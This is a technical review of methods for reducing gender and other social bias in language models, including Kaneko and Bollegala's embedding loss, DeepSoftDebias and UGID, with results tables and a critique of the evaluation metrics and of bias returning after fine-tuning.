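Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, start from two word lists. One contains gendered words such as "she" and "man", and the other contains target words such as "doctor" and "nurse", which ought to be neutral. They collected about 88,000 news sentences containing these words. For each gendered word a, they average its vectors in layer i over all its sentences, which gives v_i(a). If E_i(t, x) is the vector of the target word t in sentence x, the bias term is:

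L_bias = sum of (v_i(a)·E_i(t, x))² over all a, t and x

This is zero when every target word is at right angles to every gendered average. A model could achieve that by shrinking all its vectors to zero, so another term penalises any change from the original model:

L_keep = sum of ‖E_i(w, x) − original E_i(w, x)‖² over all layers i and all words w in the sentences with gendered words

The full loss is αL_bias + βL_keep. A search in steps of 0.1 selected α = 0.2 and β = 0.8.

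A toy model shows how the weights shift the optimum. Suppose that a single number k scales the gender component of every word. "She" has a component of k, "nurse" has 0.5k, and k is 1 in the original model. If the gendered average has length one, the loss is:

α(0.5k)² + β(k − 1)²

It is lowest at k = β / (0.25α + β).

| α | β | Component of "she" | Component of "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
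| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here "nurse" can lose its gender only if "she" loses it too. A real model has millions of weights and can treat the two words differently, but the two loss terms still conflict because the same weights produce both vectors. The two sums run over different numbers of vectors, so the chosen values don't mean that the bias term makes up a fifth of the loss.

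The bias term also penalises similarity that has nothing to do with bias. Suppose "doctor" has a dot product of 0.5 with both "he" and "she". It is equally similar to both, but its penalty is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A word with dot products of 0.1 with "he" and −0.1 with "she" is more similar to "he", but its penalty is only 0.02. The loss therefore pushes target words away from everything that "he" and "she" have in common, such as referring to a person.

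*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* penalises the difference between the scores that BERT gives to paired words when it predicts a hidden word. The method also stops BERT from using gendered words to predict nouns, or nouns to predict gendered words. On WinoBias sentences that grammar alone can resolve, the stereotype score fell from 60.61 to 54.04, where 50 is neutral. The same method without the penalty lowered the score further, to 52.27, although the penalty did help on the development sentences. Sentiment accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 57.6 to 54.1.

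### Which layers and which words

Kaneko and Bollegala applied the bias term to the first layer, the last layer or all layers. They penalised either the target word's vector alone (token level) or the vectors of all words in its sentence (sentence level). As a control, they drew the gendered and target words at random from the two lists combined.

Each cell below gives the average absolute effect size on three SEAT tests for gender, followed by the average score on five GLUE tasks.

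| Layers | Level | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT | DistilBERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.68 / 75.8 | 1.19 / 80.6 | 0.63 / 79.2 | 0.77 / 70.9 | 0.22 / 72.0 |
| All | Token | 0.46 / 74.9 | 0.23 / 68.7 | 0.12 / 67.5 | 0.73 / 71.5 | 0.19 / 73.6 |
| All | Sentence | 0.53 / 69.9 | 1.09 / 68.9 | 0.33 / 66.4 | 1.11 / 72.9 | 0.32 / 72.9 |
| Last | Token | 0.89 / 75.2 | 0.74 / 69.3 | 0.91 / 66.3 | 0.84 / 70.7 | 0.29 / 71.2 |
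| Last | Sentence | 1.21 / 75.6 | 0.87 / 66.6 | 0.28 / 68.2 | 1.06 / 72.8 | 0.39 / 70.6 |
| First | Token | 0.69 / 75.0 | 0.65 / 68.8 | 0.45 / 67.6 | 0.77 / 71.0 | 0.25 / 73.4 |
| First | Sentence | 0.74 / 74.3 | 0.68 / 68.8 | 0.68 / 67.1 | 0.78 / 70.8 | 0.27 / 73.5 |
| All, random words | Token | 0.51 / 75.9 | 0.73 / 66.5 | 0.61 / 66.7 | 0.75 / 71.6 | 0.38 / 72.6 |

Token-level training in all layers gave the lowest bias in every model. It reduced the number of significant associations from 10 to 4 out of 15, while the random control left it at 10. This is good evidence that the choice of words matters, at least in RoBERTa and ALBERT, but in BERT the control did nearly as well as the real method. DistilBERT improved slightly, but two of its associations changed direction, one of them from 0.31 to −0.83.

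These scores come from the last layer. ALBERT's average bias across all layers was 0.39 after debiasing every layer, compared with 0.67 after debiasing only the last and 0.79 after debiasing only the first. For BERT, debiasing every layer or only the last gave the same average, 0.38. Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that debiasing every layer is important, but the size of the benefit depends on the model.

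They also tested BERT on sentence pairs whose correct answer is "neutral". The average probability of that answer rose from 82.3% to 87.8%, and accuracy on ordinary inference questions barely changed. The random control reached 85.8%, so well over half the gain did not depend on assigning the words to the right lists. Projecting out the gender direction in the lowest layer gave 85.5%.

### The trade-off with accuracy

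Kaneko and Bollegala report a trade-off between accuracy and lack of bias that varies by model. BERT lost 0.9 points on GLUE, whereas RoBERTa lost 11.9 and ALBERT 11.7. The average scores for DistilBERT and ELECTRA rose, but only because of WNLI, a very small pronoun task.

With the random control, RoBERTa lost 14.1 points and ALBERT lost 12.5, although the control removed little bias from ALBERT. The large losses therefore seem to come from this kind of fine-tuning rather than from removing gender information, which fits Kaneko and Bollegala's suspicion that the two models are more sensitive to fine-tuning. A gentler training schedule might avoid the losses.

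GLUE averages can also understate how much debiasing lowers scores on examples with female words. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, scored BERT separately on the GLUE examples that contain female, male or occupation words. With the 2021 method, the average score over nine tasks fell by 0.30 points on all examples and 0.63 on those with female words. With counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which trains the model on copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped, it fell by 1.03 points on all examples and 1.64 on those with female words.

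The loss was larger for female words in all nine tasks, so the pattern is fairly convincing even though the differences are small. The figures for male words are less reliable. In one task, male words were reportedly found in 98% of the examples, which is implausibly high and may mean that the search counted the "he" in "the".

### A small network after the model

Rakshit, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *From Prejudice to Parity*, leave the language model frozen and train a small network to transform its word vectors. Their method, DeepSoftDebias, extends an older one that learned a single matrix A by minimising:

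‖(AW)ᵀ(AW) − WᵀW‖²_F + λ‖(AN)ᵀ(AB)‖²_F

W holds the vectors of all words, N those of the neutral words, and B the directions of the bias subspace. The left term preserves the dot products between words, and the right term makes neutral words orthogonal to the bias subspace. To find B, Rakshit and colleagues take opposing words, such as "he" and "she", and subtract their average from each. For race and religion, they use more than two groups.

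DeepSoftDebias replaces A with one to three residual blocks, small groups of layers that add a correction to their input. One block was enough for vectors of about 1,000 dimensions, but vectors of about 4,000 needed three. A network can bend the space as well as rotate and stretch it, so it can meet the orthogonality condition more easily. It is less clear what the network preserves, because the pseudocode compares a product of its outputs with the identity matrix rather than with the original dot products.

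Rakshit and colleagues' main test is the average cosine distance between target words and stereotyped attributes, with 1 treated as ideal. For gender, this distance rose from 0.343 to 0.917 in BERT-large, from 0.025 to 0.890 in RoBERTa and from 0.254 to 0.939 in Llama 3 8B. With INLP, it reached 0.720 in BERT-large and 0.624 in RoBERTa.

These scores show that the vectors became nearly orthogonal, but they are weak evidence about bias. RoBERTa's original score of 0.025 means that the average cosine was 0.975, so its vectors all pointed in much the same direction. Removing that shared direction would raise the score whether or not the direction was related to gender. Random vectors would score about 1 because they are nearly orthogonal.

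Two stereotype tests have a similar weakness, because random guessing gives the ideal score of 50. On CrowS-Pairs, which contrasts more and less stereotypical sentences, Rakshit and colleagues report scores of 50.38 for gender, 50.19 for race and 50.48 for religion. Each is the best result among about 15 models, whose religion scores ranged from 34.29 to 70.48. The researchers adapted the test to word vectors, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of methods that use a model's sentence probabilities.

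Rakshit and colleagues say that performance on language tasks changed by only about 2–4%, but some results changed much more. On a paraphrase task, the change in F1 ranged from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.813, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes this large suggest that the simple classifiers trained on the vectors sometimes failed altogether. The researchers also never put the altered vectors back into a language model to see what it would write.

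### UGID

*UGID* (Ding, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to process two sentences in the same way if they differ only in a social attribute, for example if one has "he" where the other has "she". It treats the model as a graph. The nodes are the hidden states, which are the model's internal vectors for each token, and the edges are the attention weights, which determine how much information moves between tokens.

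UGID, short for Unified Graph Isomorphism for Debiasing, does not compare every edge. In each attention head, it gives token t one number:

λ_t = attention that t receives, adjusted for text length − attention that t pays to itself

These numbers are the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix. They are easy to compute because the model processes text from left to right, which leaves half of the attention matrix empty. The edge loss is the weighted sum of (λ_t − λ′_t)², where the prime marks values from the other sentence. The node loss is the weighted sum of ‖h_t − h′_t‖², where h_t is the token's hidden state. Both losses give more weight to tokens that the pronoun attends to, and leave out the first token, which tends to absorb spare attention.

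Matching these numbers is a weaker condition than matching the graph, because "doctor" would have the same value in both sentences if it received 0.3 from the pronoun in one and 0.3 from a later verb in the other.

The node loss is narrower still, because only the pronoun's own hidden state contributes to it as the formula stands. Tokens before the pronoun have identical hidden states in both sentences, because the model has not yet processed the word that differs. Tokens after the pronoun have a weight of zero, because the pronoun cannot attend to them. The loss therefore trains the model to represent "he" and "she" identically.

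Other terms act on the output:

- The logit loss, (log P(he | x) − log P(she | x′))², makes the two pronouns equally likely in their respective sentences.
- Two stability terms keep the strongest attention weights, and the predictions for words unrelated to gender, close to those of the original model.
- For pairs that differ in gender by definition, such as "king" and "queen", the model only has to keep its original predictions.

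Ding and colleagues trained on just ten occupation pairs and six definitional pairs. They tested models from the Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma 2 families with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. A bias ratio of 1 is neutral, and KLAAD is an earlier method that adjusts attention.

| Method | Bias, familiar prompts | Bias, new prompts | Hidden-state gap | Accuracy on definitional words |
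|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.14 | 9.00 | 5.198 | 100% |
| CDA | 1.16 | 1.16 | 3.813 | 100% |
| KLAAD | 1.03 | 0.98 | 3.576 | 50% |
| UGID | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.058 | 100% |

UGID nearly eliminated the measured bias, but so did the simpler methods. UGID differs from them in its small hidden-state gap, the average distance between the two sentences' hidden states in layers 13, 15 and 17. Ding and colleagues interpret the small gap as a sign that the model's knowledge is intact, but it compares two sentences in the same model, not the model before and after training. A gap near zero means that later layers receive almost no information about which pronoun the sentence contained, although they may need it to determine whom the pronoun refers to.

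The accuracy on definitional words provides limited reassurance, because every model scored 0%, 50%, 75% or 100%, which suggests that the test had very few items. When Ding and colleagues applied UGID to regional bias, the ratio fell from 433 to 0.97, but accuracy on definitional words halved.

The results on established benchmarks were mixed. On BOLD, which measures bias in generated text, UGID cut the score from 11.34 to 2.00, but CDA and KLAAD scored lower, at 1.04 and 1.27. UGID had the lowest bias, by small margins, on HolisticBias (0.241, against 0.246 for CDA) and RealToxicityPrompts (0.003 against 0.005). Its bias ratio on familiar prompts was between 0.94 and 1.15 in the other four models. For new prompts in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reported mean (2.14) exceeds the reported maximum (1.42), so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

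### Does bias move between attention and hidden states?

Ding and colleagues justify the two internal losses by arguing that if training constrains only attention, a large model will store the bias in its hidden states instead. They support this with plots in which constraining attention reduced bias in GPT-2 but had much less effect in Llama 3. Their ablations, which remove parts of the loss, are a more direct test of this claim.

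| Losses removed | Bias ratio | Edge gap | Hidden-state gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 7.14 | 0.211 | 5.198 |
| Edge, node and logit | 4.56 | 0.217 | 5.260 |
| Edge and node | 1.03 | 0.207 | 5.224 |
| Node | 1.04 | 0.011 | 0.653 |
| Edge | 1.00 | 0.009 | 0.063 |
| None, full UGID | 0.94 | 0.007 | 0.058 |

The logit loss accounts for most of the change in behaviour. Adding it alone reduced the bias ratio from 4.56 to 1.03. Adding the edge and node losses as well moved the ratio to 0.94, slightly further from neutral.

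The results also contradict the simplest version of the migration claim, that constraining one part of the model moves bias into the other. When training constrained attention but not hidden states, the hidden-state gap fell by 88%. Constraining only the hidden states, with the node loss, closed the attention gap almost completely. Constraining either part therefore removes most of the gap in the other.

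A stricter test would use the edge loss without the logit loss, because the logit loss could be suppressing any bias that moved. The ablations don't include this test. They also measure gaps only in the layers that UGID trains. The bias could have moved to other layers, and finding it would require a new probe in each one. So far, UGID shows that training can make a model's internal processing of two pronouns nearly identical, but not that this is necessary to prevent biased output.

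Ding and colleagues also write that two versions without the definitional pairs suffered a "safety collapse", but their table shows 100% accuracy on definitional words for every version.

### Training compared with editing a frozen model

Editing usually needs fewer resources to set up than training. A projection needs only enough sentences to estimate a direction, and ISR runs in minutes without a graphics card. Kaneko and Bollegala's training needed one, though a single consumer card was enough. Each UGID training step took about twice as long as an ordinary one (0.42 seconds instead of 0.20), but used less memory because UGID updates few weights. Once set up, a trained model runs at its original speed, whereas a projection inside the model adds a small calculation every time it runs.

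A projection is also easier to undo than fine-tuning, because it leaves the original weights unchanged and the user can switch it off or replace the direction. Reliably undoing fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the old weights. UGID's updates could be stored separately, but Ding and colleagues merge them into the model to keep it fast.

Debiasing by training changes the model itself, but bias often returns when the model is fine-tuned again for a particular task. In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) debiased seven BERT-type models with three methods: the 2021 method, CDA, and one based on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. All three reduced bias on tests of the models themselves. But on two of three tasks, predicting occupations and judging inferences, the debiased models tended to show more bias after fine-tuning than models that had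 not been debiased.

Bias, measured every 500 steps, rose during fine-tuning in both the original and the debiased models. One likely source is the task data, since masculine words outnumbered feminine ones by 139,575 to 55,588 in the inference data. The labels can also add bias, for example if "a nurse is walking" is labelled as implying "a woman is walking". The sentence-similarity task, where debiasing held up best, had by far the least training data.

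Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, fine-tuned a BERT model debiased with CDA, varying the amount of task data and the share of sentences with female words. Fine-tuning did not bring the model's bias much below its level after debiasing. With little task data, the bias score stayed near that level, and with more it rose to about 55, where 50 is neutral. They attribute the rise to forgetting, because fine-tuning shifted the attention heads that debiasing had changed. Their remedy penalises changes to the heads that debiasing had successfully altered.

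Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *RobustDebias*, also report that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies bias in BERT models. They propose debiasing during fine-tuning, with training that guards against poor results on unfavourable mixes of data instead of minimising the average error. However, *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that its debiasing carries over to other variants of the same model, and infers that biases from the original training survive fine-tuning. If so, debiasing the base model is still worthwhile, but it does not protect against bias in new data.

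Further training would probably weaken a projection too, because training changes the direction that the projection was meant to remove. If the model stays frozen, the projection keeps working. There seems to be no study that fine-tunes the same model after each kind of debiasing and compares how much bias returns.

When the test is repeated after fine-tuning, it should also cover social groups that the debiasing did not target. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that debiasing aimed at one category made models significantly less useful in most runs and often increased bias in another category.
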